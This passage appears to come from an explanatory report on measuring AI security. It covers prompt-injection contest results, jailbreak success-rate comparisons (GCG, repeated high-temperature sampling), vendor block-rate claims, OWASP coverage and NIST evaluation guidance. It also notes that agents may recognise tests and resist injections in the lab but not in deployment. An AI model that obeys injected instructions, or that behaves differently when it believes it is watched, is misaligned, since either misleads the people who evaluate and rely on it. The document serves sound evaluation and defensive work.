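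Because the participants knew so much, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems reasonable for attackers of similar skill who know less, but attackers with more skill, time or money could exceed them. The rates also include every exploratory attempt. When the team replayed the selected attacks, they succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about five times the contest rates of 0.5% and 8.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the contest by a wide margin, but the replayed attacks succeeded more often on Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

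An earlier contest shows a larger effect of selection. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. Just over 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. The benchmark they built from the contest data had an attack success rate of nearly 100% on all the agents they tested. The two rates don't conflict, because the first covers people's attempts to find attacks that work and the benchmark was assembled after that search.

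The Arena is better evidence for comparing models than for predicting how often real attacks will succeed. Each participant saw the anonymous models in a different order, which reduced the chance that participants would concentrate on a well-known model. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and attack success rates showed no clear relation to the number of participants attacking a model. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

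The sample still differs between models, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave and three models that could not process images skipped the screen-based scenarios. The published intervals also do not account for the choice of scenarios. The interval for tool use runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, but the contest had at most 18 tool-use scenarios. If the success rates of those scenarios had a standard deviation of four percentage points, the choice of scenarios alone would add about two points of uncertainty either way.

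### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare attack success rates. They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and how often each occurs, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal.

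The first condition, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment with the share alive after three years on the old one. A larger trial would make both figures more precise without making the comparison fair. The second condition, measurement validity, requires that the published rates accurately measure the underlying probabilities. Confidence intervals and significance tests account for chance variation, so they can't fix a failure of either condition.

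A paper on jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation on the model Llama 2 13B, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies to each harmful request under each of 49 settings, then picked the most promising of the 392 replies for scoring. GCG had only one reply scored per request. If a single reply has even a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The difference between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

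Chouldechova's team then repeated the experiment with 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, because many requests that had almost never worked at lower temperatures occasionally worked at higher ones. Much of the apparent benefit of changing the settings came from counting a request as a success if any of its many replies succeeded.

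The same problem affected a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified request only once. When Chouldechova's team sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different scorers, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but the result makes it doubtful that many of the more elaborate methods beat repeating the request.

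Testers can fairly compare GCG and Generation Exploitation by giving both the same number of attempts or the same amount of computing. GCG's search can take 256,000 queries for each request, far more than the 392 replies that Generation Exploitation uses. A tester who wants to know which method achieves more for a given amount of computing could reasonably compare them at equal computing, as long as they state this in the report and count the computing both methods use.

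The choice of requests can also strongly affect a result. The comparison of 17 methods used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Attacks in its political activities category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in that category, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have a very high attack success rate while doing little or nothing wrong.

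A scorer whose errors differ between systems can also distort a comparison even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. In one example from the paper, the true attack success rate is 50% on both systems and the scorer judges 80% of the replies from each correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues, like Fiedler, want separate error rates for each system. They also recommend separate rates for each attack method.

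These conditions rule out many comparisons between figures from different publications. Readers often cannot tell whether the conditions hold, because papers omit the method used to calculate the rate. The conditions do not apply to testers who only want to find examples of harmful behaviour, because a single confirmed success shows that an attack is possible, whatever the denominator.

### What tests can certify, and the case for fixed suites

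A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed one does not prove that it has none. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the independent research organisation Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), builds on this asymmetry to argue that no existing test can measure how secure an AI system is. In BIML's announcement (2026), co-author Gary McGraw compares AI benchmarks to penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. He calls penetration testing a "badness-ometer" that "tops out at 'who knows?'" because it can show that a system is clearly insecure, but its best possible result means only that the testers found nothing. McGraw made a similar case about ordinary software in *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, a 2006 article in the magazine Dr. Dobb's.

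BIML gives further reasons to distrust benchmark scores. Publishing a benchmark can contaminate it, because its contents can end up in training data. Benchmarks also measure narrow tasks, while security is a property of a whole system. BIML wants more effort to go into how AI systems are built, including control over training data, and into research on what happens inside models. It cites the history of software security, which moved from penetration testing to code review, design analysis and eventually standards for how companies develop software.

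The asymmetry is sound, and it applies to every upper bound in security testing. A bound of 1% applies only to attacks like those in the test, no matter how many attempts fail. Some of BIML's other evidence is less relevant to tests of resistance. It cites research from UC Berkeley in which agents could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a single task. Those benchmarks measure what agents can do, so the agent gains by cheating. In a test of whether an email assistant resists injections, the more likely problem is that a developer tunes the assistant to the test. BIML's alternative also needs more evidence, since one of BIML's own priorities is to find out which development practices reliably reduce risk in AI systems.

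BIML accepts that benchmarks can compare models on specific tasks, and fixed suites work well for this. According to the figures Schneier quotes, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, but barely changed between GPT-5.5 (20.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%). Testing each model with newly invented attacks would have made it much harder to tell whether the models or the attacks had changed. The comparison still applies only to that benchmark. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, but that result cannot be compared with another developer's score on a different test.

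Fixed suites also work as regression tests, which engineers run after every change to check that old problems have not returned. A developer who updates a model, a prompt or a filter can rerun all the attacks that once worked and investigate any that work again. The sampling frame is not a problem here because the claim covers only the attacks on the list. Harmless cases are useful too. The ten samples without injections in *CodeIPI* show whether an agent has started to treat harmless content as an attack.

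Test suites become less useful as general measures of security as they age. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers kept using early collections of network intrusions for more than a decade, though the data was obsolete within two years. They compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's spending changes, and suggest keeping a stable set of tests for comparison over time alongside a live set drawn from recent discoveries. Testers who do this should publish a separate rate for each set, since adding harder attacks to a pooled score could make an unchanged system look less secure than before.

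## Test counts and coverage in vendors' claims

Companies that sell AI security products usually advertise how many attacks a test used and how much of a well-known list of threats it covered. Even accurate figures can be weak evidence that the product works.

F5, a network and application security vendor, makes AI Guardrails, a filter that inspects messages between users and an AI model. In March, F5 (2026) announced that the filter had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks in a test by SecureIQLab, a commercial laboratory in Texas, for a score of 98.36%. On its product page, F5 rounds the number of attacks up to "20K+" and describes it as "ensuring breadth and statistical confidence in the results". F5 published the counts, so readers can calculate a confidence interval themselves. If the attacks were independent, the Wilson interval for the attack success rate would be 1.5% to 1.8%.

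### Ten thousand prompts from twenty templates

Suppose a vendor writes 20 attack templates, uses a program to generate 500 variants of each, and finds that none of the 10,000 prompts succeeds. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the attack success rate. But variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect (the factor by which related tests increase the variance) is

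1 + 499 × 0.5 = 250.5

The 10,000 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 40 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to about 7%.

| Templates | Variants of each | Prompts | Correlation | Effective number of tests | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 40 | 7.2% |
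| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 392 | 0.8% |

Generating ten times as many variants leaves the bound at 7.2%, but writing ten times as many templates, with the same total number of prompts, lowers it to 0.8%. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no successes, so the cautious bound for the vendor's original 20 templates is 13.9%.

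F5's announcement does not give the number of distinct attack designs behind the 19,679 cases. If there were 200, with equal numbers of variants and a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the attack success rate would widen to between 0.8% and 3.4%. With 20 designs, it would run from 0.2% to 11.5%. The correlation can be estimated from the results because 323 attacks got through. A table of attempts and successes for each design would show whether those 323 came from many designs or nearly all from one.

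In a second test, SecureIQLab paired the filter with F5's web firewall. The combination blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% for the filter in the first test, so the share getting through was about seven times as high. The second test divided about 2,000 attacks and harmless requests among roughly 40 test cases, an average of 50 per case, so its figure for injections may be imprecise. Even so, a buyer who saw only the first result would expect far fewer injections to get through.

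### The case for variation

Vendors have good reasons to build large, varied test suites. A filter that recognises an attack in plain English may miss the same attack in Welsh or in an encoded form, and attackers can generate variants as easily as testers can. Ahmed Garhy, head of engineering at SecureIQLab, argues in a company statement that fixed test scripts are out of date before the results come out (SecureIQLab, 2026). The laboratory instead uses AI agents to generate and adapt its attacks.

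Variants of a template are also more informative when the disguise affects the result more than the underlying message does. The correlation between variants may then be low, and with a correlation of 0.1, the 20 templates give a bound of 1.5%. The effective number of tests hardly matters for finding weaknesses, because one successful attack is enough to reveal a weakness.

A broad test can reveal problems that a narrow one would miss. SecureIQLab compared 12 web application firewalls in August 2026. Eleven scored 100% against attacks that flood a website with requests, but six scored zero at protecting WebSocket connections, which keep a channel open between a browser and a server. Nine scored 100% against prompt injection, while the lowest score was 35%.

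These arguments support using large test suites, but not treating the total number of tests as a measure of confidence. A vendor could report the numbers of templates, disguises and prompts separately. A tester who changes the attacks during testing also needs to run a fixed set of attacks on every product to compare them.

### What "covers the OWASP Top 10" means

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on large language models. The top three in the August edition (OWASP, 2026) are, in order, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more freedom to act than is safe. Security teams use the list as a coverage checklist, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

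A suite with one test in each of ten categories covers 100% of the categories. If all ten attacks fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the average attack success rate is 26%. For any single category, the bound is 95%, because an attack that usually works will still sometimes fail. The "prompt injection" category includes instructions typed by the user, hidden in a web page, concealed in an image or planted in an agent's memory, and one test of any of these is enough to count the category as covered.

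SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a plan for comparing AI firewalls, promises an assessment "across the OWASP Top 10" (2025 edition). The plan has 24 attack scenarios, including several for prompt injection but only one for excessive agency. None covers supply-chain risks, such as a tampered model. This omission is sensible because a firewall that inspects messages is unlikely to discover where a model came from. But the table that maps the scenarios to OWASP's categories partly hides the gap by labeling one scenario "LLM03: Training Data Poisoning", a title from an older edition. In the 2025 edition, LLM03 is the supply chain, so a reader who checks only the category numbers would think the plan covers it.

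The list also determines which attacks count in the denominator. F5 advertises that its combined products block "97% of all LLM attacks", but the only categories it names are prompt injection and improper output handling, two of the ten on OWASP's list. Attentive readers can see how narrow the claim may be because F5 names both categories in the same sentence as the figure, but a buyer who hears only the figure would miss this.

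New editions can change what counts as full coverage too. The 2025 list had an entry for leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new edition widens this entry to cover all hidden context, including descriptions of the model's tools and text retrieved from company documents. A product that passed every test for the old entry may never have been tested on the new material. OWASP also has a separate top ten for AI agents. A suite that covers all of the first list and none of the second covers 100% of one list but only half of the two combined. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that neither list is a compliance framework, so a product cannot be certified against either, although the term "OWASP-compliant" might suggest that it can.

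### How much each category should count

Averaging the ten categories equally can misstate the share of attacks a product blocks, because attackers have no reason to divide their efforts equally. Suppose a product blocks every attack in nine categories and half of those in the tenth, prompt injection, for an average score of 95%. If 60% of the attacks it faces are prompt injections, it will block only 70% of attacks overall. Neither figure accounts for how much harm each attack does.

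OWASP's ranking shows how hard it is to choose better weights. A vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the 2026 ranking, and an analysis of recorded incidents for the rest. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and could classify 6,639 of them. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident record alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record.

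OWASP attributes the low number of injection incidents to the effort that companies put into defending against them. That is plausible, but victims may also fail to notice injections or have no reason to report them to a vulnerability database. The incident counts are consistent with all of these explanations, and neither the vote nor the counts measure how often a particular company's email assistant will be attacked. A buyer has to weight the categories for the product's intended use, and needs the results for each category to do so.

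Pooling all the attacks, as F5 does for its 98.36%, weights each category by its number of prompts, so generating more variants of attacks that the product handles well raises the score. F5's announcement gives rates for five of the ten categories, and all five are above the overall score, so the other five must have scored lower on average. F5 presents four of the published rates as its strongest results, and its product page adds a lower one, 95.7% for unsafe outputs.

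A block rate also doesn't measure what happens after an attack gets through. OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to build the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when an attack on the model succeeds. A company could follow that advice well by restricting an agent to one customer's records, even though this wouldn't improve its block rate.

### Block rates and false positives

A block rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate (the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks) measured at the same settings. Many filters calculate a suspicion score for each message and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages, so a vendor can obtain almost any block rate by choosing the threshold.

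Even a small false positive rate matters because attacks are usually rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it blocks 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the messages it blocks are harmless, and the staff who review them may soon stop looking closely.

In SecureIQLab's comparison of web firewalls, every product received the same 1,452 harmless requests. Four products blocked none of them, the median was nine blocked requests, and the worst product blocked 275, or 18.9%. If the requests were independent, the upper bound on the false positive rate of those four products for similar requests is 0.2%. The language model tests, which SecureIQLab scored separately, included only 35 harmless requests. A filter that allowed all 35 could still have a false positive rate of 8.2%.

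F5's announcement of the 98.36% score gives no false positive rate. Some vendors do publish one, including Palo Alto Networks, which advertises a perfect score for avoiding false positives in SecureIQLab's test of cloud firewalls, alongside the test's count of more than 4,500 attacks. CyberRatings, another testing organisation, handled the trade-off between blocking attacks and avoiding false positives by adjusting each network firewall until it no longer blocked any legitimate traffic in the test. This makes the comparison between products fairer, although customers may use different settings, and a firewall with no false positives on one sample may still have some on the next.

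### Results that never appear

A vendor can run many tests and publish only the best result. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of attacks, and the vendor runs ten separate suites of 100 independent attacks. In any one suite, the chance that at most one attack succeeds is about 4%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the ten is 31%. The vendor could then announce that the filter blocked 99 of 100 attacks, with an upper bound of 4.7% on the attack success rate. The calculation would be correct for a single planned suite, but the bound is below the true rate of 5%, and readers cannot tell that the vendor ran nine other suites.

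Stopping a test when the results look favourable has a similar effect. Suppose a vendor compares its product with an equally good rival, checks for a significant difference after each of ten equal batches of attacks, and stops as soon as one appears. The chance of finding a difference that isn't real rises from 5% to about 19%, and half of these false findings favour the vendor. The vendor can avoid this by fixing the number of attacks in advance or by using a sequential method, which sets stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated checks.

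The vendor can also fit the test to the product. A filter trained mostly on English attacks will look better in an English test suite, and a comparison is unfair if the vendor's engineers configure their own product carefully but leave the rival's on default settings. SecureIQLab's test plan for AI firewalls guards against uneven configuration by using each vendor's recommended defaults without custom tuning.

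Paying an outside laboratory removes only some of these problems. F5 hired SecureIQLab to test AI Guardrails and states that it had no part in designing or running the test. If so, F5 could not have adjusted the attacks to suit its filter. But companies have little reason to advertise poor results, so the commissioned tests that reach the public are likely to be favorable.

Even public comparisons can leave out scores. SecureIQLab's *2024 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Validation Report v3.0* (2024), a test of web firewalls, prints "Contact SecureIQLab" in place of scores for Akamai and Fastly. Akamai has since promoted its result in the laboratory's 2025 comparison of four vendors. The missing 2024 scores may have been good or bad, and the reasons for their absence are unknown, so an average of the published scores cannot represent the whole market.

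### SecureIQLab's test and the AMTSO standard

In March, SecureIQLab (2026) announced its comparison of AI firewalls, describing it as the first independent one of its kind and funded entirely by the laboratory. It considered 18 products, including F5's. Eight of the 32 scenarios in the test plan check for false positives, using harmless content such as security training that quotes an injection, a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card, and a long contract that could look like an attempt to overload the system.

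The scoring gives credit for detection as well as prevention. Blocking and logging an attack earns 100%, blocking it without logging it earns 75%, and logging it without blocking it earns 25%. A product that blocks every attack and logs none would score 75%, the same as one that blocks and logs three quarters of attacks and misses the rest. Because these scores are not block rates, buyers should not compare them with F5's 98.36%, which is the share of attacks its filter blocked.

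Vendors see preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. If SecureIQLab finds a configuration error, it retests the product, and it applies any change in scoring to every vendor. Retesting corrects mistakes, but it may also push scores upward, since a vendor will dispute the attacks its product missed and not the ones it blocked by luck. Vendors can withdraw until the dispute period ends, but only on limited grounds, such as the product not being generally available. A vendor that withdraws after testing appears in the results as "Tested, not published", so readers know that a result is missing.

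The comparison follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2017), an approved draft, describes the standard as covering what testers and vendors must communicate to each other in public and private tests. SecureIQLab used version 1.3, and the attestations it signed include these commitments:

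- to announce the test publicly on AMTSO's website
- to tell all participants about any known imbalance in the test's design
- to disclose how it funded the test
- to disclose material conflicts of interest
- to analyse all products fairly and equally, without charging a vendor extra for being a test subject

The public test plan is probably AMTSO's most useful requirement against selective reporting, because it makes an unfavourable test harder to hide. But the attestations don't set a minimum number of distinct attacks or require a confidence interval, so a test can comply with the standard and still report a result to two decimal places from 20 templates.

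The disclosure rules matter here because SecureIQLab has commercial relationships with some of the vendors it tests. It did commissioned work for F5, and it sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. A laboratory that sells marketing rights earns more when vendors like their results, though neither arrangement means the scores are wrong. The comparative report should state which tested vendors are also clients.

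SecureIQLab aimed to publish its results before the Black Hat security conference in August. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the public register's entry for the test, lists July 20 as the publication date. No results for the AI firewalls appear to have come out by early December 2026. The August results described above came from the separate test of web firewalls.

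### NSS Labs and products with different features

The method NSS Labs (2026) released in April uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations and hides some test cases from vendors. Like any other test count, the number of variations can overstate how much information the tests provide. If 300,000 variations came from 300 designs, and results for variations of the same design had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 600 independent tests.

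NSS Labs expects no product to have every feature, so it tests each one on the features its vendor has publicly documented. It does not aim to name a single winner. This suits a buyer who is combining several layers of protection and wants to know whether each one works. It would also be odd to fail a prompt filter for not controlling an agent's tools if its vendor never said it could.

Overall scores can be misleading when products have different features. Suppose product A has only a prompt injection filter, which blocks 98% of attacks. Product B has an equally good filter and also controls the tools an agent may use, where it blocks 80% of attacks. If the overall score is the average over documented features, A scores 98% and B scores 89%. B's extra feature lowers its score, even though B protects its customers at least as well as A in both areas. A vendor could raise its score by removing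 a weak feature from its documentation before the test.

SecureIQLab took the opposite approach in its web firewall test, where six products scored zero on WebSocket protection and at least one of them did not support WebSocket connections. That score accurately describes the protection a customer would get, but it does not distinguish a missing feature from a failed one. A table with a row for each product and a column for each type of attack, marked "not supported" where necessary, would let buyers compare products on the features they share and count the gaps that matter to them as zero. In a statement from SecureIQLab (2026), AMTSO's chief operating officer, John Hawes, says that when results vary widely, buyers should first ask whether the tester applied the method equally to every product. With NSS Labs' method, they also need to ask which parts of it applied to each product.

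F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) acknowledges that there are no broadly accepted standards for testing whether AI security controls work, and describes guidance for buyers that NSS Labs wrote with F5, Amazon's cloud division AWS, and Microsoft. The three vendors see many real deployments, so their advice is useful, but they also have an interest in which features buyers learn to ask for.

### Regulators and unsupported claims

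In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv Technologies had exaggerated how well its AI-assisted scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless items at school entrances. The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its detection accuracy, false alarm rates or test results, and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts.

The following month, the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software for uses such as home security. The company had claimed that photographs and videos could not fool its system, but the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the complaint, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

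## What standards bodies ask of evaluation reports

Standards bodies try to specify in advance what a test report should contain, while the FTC can act against a misleading claim once a company has made it. Most of the standards bodies' guidance on AI evaluation is voluntary. Much of it covers how well AI systems perform tasks rather than how well they resist attack, so security testers have to work out which parts apply to their tests.

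### NIST's draft practices

The closest thing to a US standard for reporting AI test results is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released it on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI systems. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

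By October 12, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the centre had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Documents from before the change, including AI 800-2, use the old name.

The last part of the draft covers analysis and reporting. Practice 3.1 is about statistical analysis and uncertainty, and the trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NIST wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes passages from the draft that name the same two sources of chance variation that Miller separates, the model's random choice of words and the choice of test items. The quoted passages also warn that prompt format and task conditions can shift a result, randomly or always in the same direction,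 in ways the analysis does not account for.

Practice 3.1 draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, a 2015 guide to uncertainty in every kind of measurement NIST makes. Under the guide, a measurement starts with a definition of the measurand, the quantity that someone wants to know, and a model of how the data relate to it. Uncertainty is the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. Sampling error is only one part of that doubt. Independent parts combine as

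combined standard uncertainty = √( u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + … )

Suppose a tester runs 200 different attacks once each and 20 succeed. The standard error from sampling is 2.1 percentage points. If uncertainty about the scorer adds 1.5 points, and rewording the agent's standing instructions typically moves the rate by 2 points, the combined standard error is 3.3 points. The 95% interval widens from about 6–14% to about 4–16%. Running 2,000 attacks would cut the sampling error to 0.7 points but the combined error only to 2.6, so the tester would do better to spend the money on the scorer or on trying other wordings.

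Defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured, may be the hardest step in a security test. The success rate of the 200 attacks tested, the success rate of similar attacks, and the success rate of an attacker allowed fifteen attempts are different quantities, so a report has to state which one its interval describes.

In Practice 3.2, on sharing evaluation details and data, NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. For a security test, a table listing the scenario, run and outcome of each attempt would let a reader calculate most of the statistics in the earlier sections: the clustered standard error, the number of scenarios with at least one success, and a paired comparison with another system. Transcripts would also let the reader check the scoring.

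Publishing attacks that work makes them available to attackers and to developers who may train against them. Most of the calculations need only the outcomes, so a tester can publish a numbered list of scenarios with a general description of each attack, keep the wording private, and show the transcripts to an auditor under an agreement.

Under Practice 3.3, reports should make qualified claims, which ExecutiveGov describes as limiting claims to what the evaluation covered. "The agent is secure against prompt injection" would be too broad whatever the data. A claim such as "None of 300 known injections succeeded against version 2.1 with its filter on" could be acceptable, although it still needs an upper bound on the success rate. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that people without technical training also use evaluation results, such as in insurance underwriting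 and regulatory compliance. These readers may never see the qualifications if a vendor puts them in an appendix and the percentage in a headline.

### Guidance written for capability tests

NIST's draft focuses on measuring what models can do, although its introduction notes that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The statistics carry over, because an interval for a success rate has the same formula whether the model or an attacker succeeds. But while an evaluator who prompts a model badly in a capability test will probably understate what it can do, one who attacks it badly in a security test will overstate how safe it is. NIST's agent-hijacking study showed how large that overstatement can be.

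CAISI said in January that it expected to produce guidelines for further types of evaluation. NIST announced the next draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24, and comments are open until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence. Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do a task, so this guidance is again about what AI can do.

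*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, is broader and has more room for security tests. It sets out a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment of an AI system. The assessment is made up of "events" that each produce data on something the organisation wants to measure, and an attack suite could be one of them. The framework helps an organisation decide what to test, whereas AI 800-2 is more specific about how to report the result, and AI 800-3, NIST's report on statistical models, covers some of the calculations.

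### Repeated runs, worst cases and severity

In a comment dated March 31, 2026, Princeton University researchers welcome the draft but argue that it gives reliability too little attention. Their evidence is a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve measures of reliability. They found that reliability improved much less than accuracy in models released between early 2024 and late 2025. They call the findings preliminary, and the models are now old, but most of their proposals don't depend on how current models perform.

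The Princeton team wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The draft lists the number of runs per test item as a setting and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The team ran each task five times to tell recurring failures from scattered ones, a distinction NIST also makes in its statistical model.

Five runs may be too few for a security test. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail in all five runs about 59% of the time, and the scenario will look safe. Consistency is also less clearly good when someone is attacking, because if an agent falls for the same injection every time, an attacker who finds that injection can rely on it.

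The researchers also want reports to include the worst outcomes as well as the average. The draft acknowledges that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour, but discusses this under the choice of objectives, not under analysis. A scenario can look worse than the others by chance. If a tester runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and every attack has the same true success rate of 5%, there is a 55% chance that at least one scenario will show a rate of 20% or more. A report that names the worst scenario should therefore include a second set of runs on that scenario alone.

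For security tests, the most useful proposal is to measure severity, because an attack success rate counts every success equally. The Princeton team had a language model check full transcripts against a list of rules, quote the evidence for each violation and rate its severity. On τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which an overall score would not have shown.

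When a report covers severity, its estimates for the worst harms are the least precise. If 20 of 1,000 independent attempts succeed, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the attack success rate is 1.2% to 3.1%. If one of the 20 leaked a password and the other 19 only misfiled emails, the interval for leaks is 0.0025% to 0.56%, and its upper end is about 220 times its lower end. An estimate of the average harm per attack would be nearly as uncertain, since most of the harm comes from the leaks. A count and an interval for each severity level are more informative than a single score weighted by harm.

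The comment supports Practice 3.3 and suggests adding to it. A single run should not count as proof that a system is reliable, and a claim should state whether a person will supervise the system. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when someone checks its work and inadequate when nobody does. The same applies to an agent that resists 98% of injections. Human approval helps, however, only if the approver can see what the agent is really about to do.

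Some of the Princeton measures need explanation in a security report. Their definition of robustness, for example, is that an agent copes with server faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. None of these involves an attacker, so an agent could be very robust in this sense and still obey a malicious email.

### The International Network's guidance

*Best Practice* was produced by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes whose ten members include Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It is the network's first guidance of the kind, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a post published on July 23, 2026, by the AI Security Institute, the British member. *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2, is written for outside evaluators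 who use existing tests, and has no legal force.

According to the document, evaluators should define precisely what they are measuring, and state what they will cover and leave out, before running any tests. They should measure each component separately and record the model's version and provider, whether its safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them. Because providers can change a model without announcing it, evaluators should also check early results against published scores and investigate large differences.

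The document recommends a power analysis, where possible, to decide how many test items to use. It also recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals with the results, but only in a single sentence in a list of common problems to look for when debugging. It doesn't discuss which interval to use, how to handle related test items or what to do when no attempt succeeds.

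Its advice on splitting the data is more useful for security. Evaluators often try several prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, a process called elicitation. The document recommends using a few items for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for a final test that the evaluators don't look at until the tuning is finished. In a security test, the attack needs tuning, so a red team could develop its injections on one set of tasks and report the success rate only on another, as NIST did in its hijacking study.

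With 100 scenarios, such a split leaves only 20 to 30 for the final set. If no attack succeeds in a single run of each, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 13.9% for 20 scenarios and 9.5% for 30. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes 299 scenarios in the final set, or roughly 1,000 to 1,500 in all. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more, so a security tester with few scenarios should probably keep a larger share of them for the final test.

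Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If an agent's reasoning mentions that it is probably being evaluated, the Network wants evaluators to report this and discuss how it might affect the result. This matters particularly in injection tests, where a crude fake email may reveal both the attack and the test. The agent could then resist in the laboratory but obey a more convincing email at work. Even if its reasoning doesn't mention a test, the agent may have recognised one.

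### What the network leaves out

The document excludes red-team testing, including automated forms such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes the interpretation of results and agentic evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to agentic evaluations. These limits are reasonable for a first document, but they rule out a test of whether an AI agent resists injections, which is both red-team testing and an agentic evaluation. They also rule out a buyer's question about the result, because answering it requires interpretation.

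An evaluator could follow all the advice and still produce a weak security test. Suppose the evaluator runs 300 published injections, documents the model and its settings, checks the scorer against human labels, and reports no successes, with a correctly calculated upper bound of 1% on the success rate. The guidance would not require the evaluator to let an attacker adjust the injections after seeing them fail. The evaluator also would not have to report how much the attacker knew about the system, how many attempts the attacker could make, or whether the developer had trained against the same 300 injections, although the document recommends considering contamination when choosing a test.

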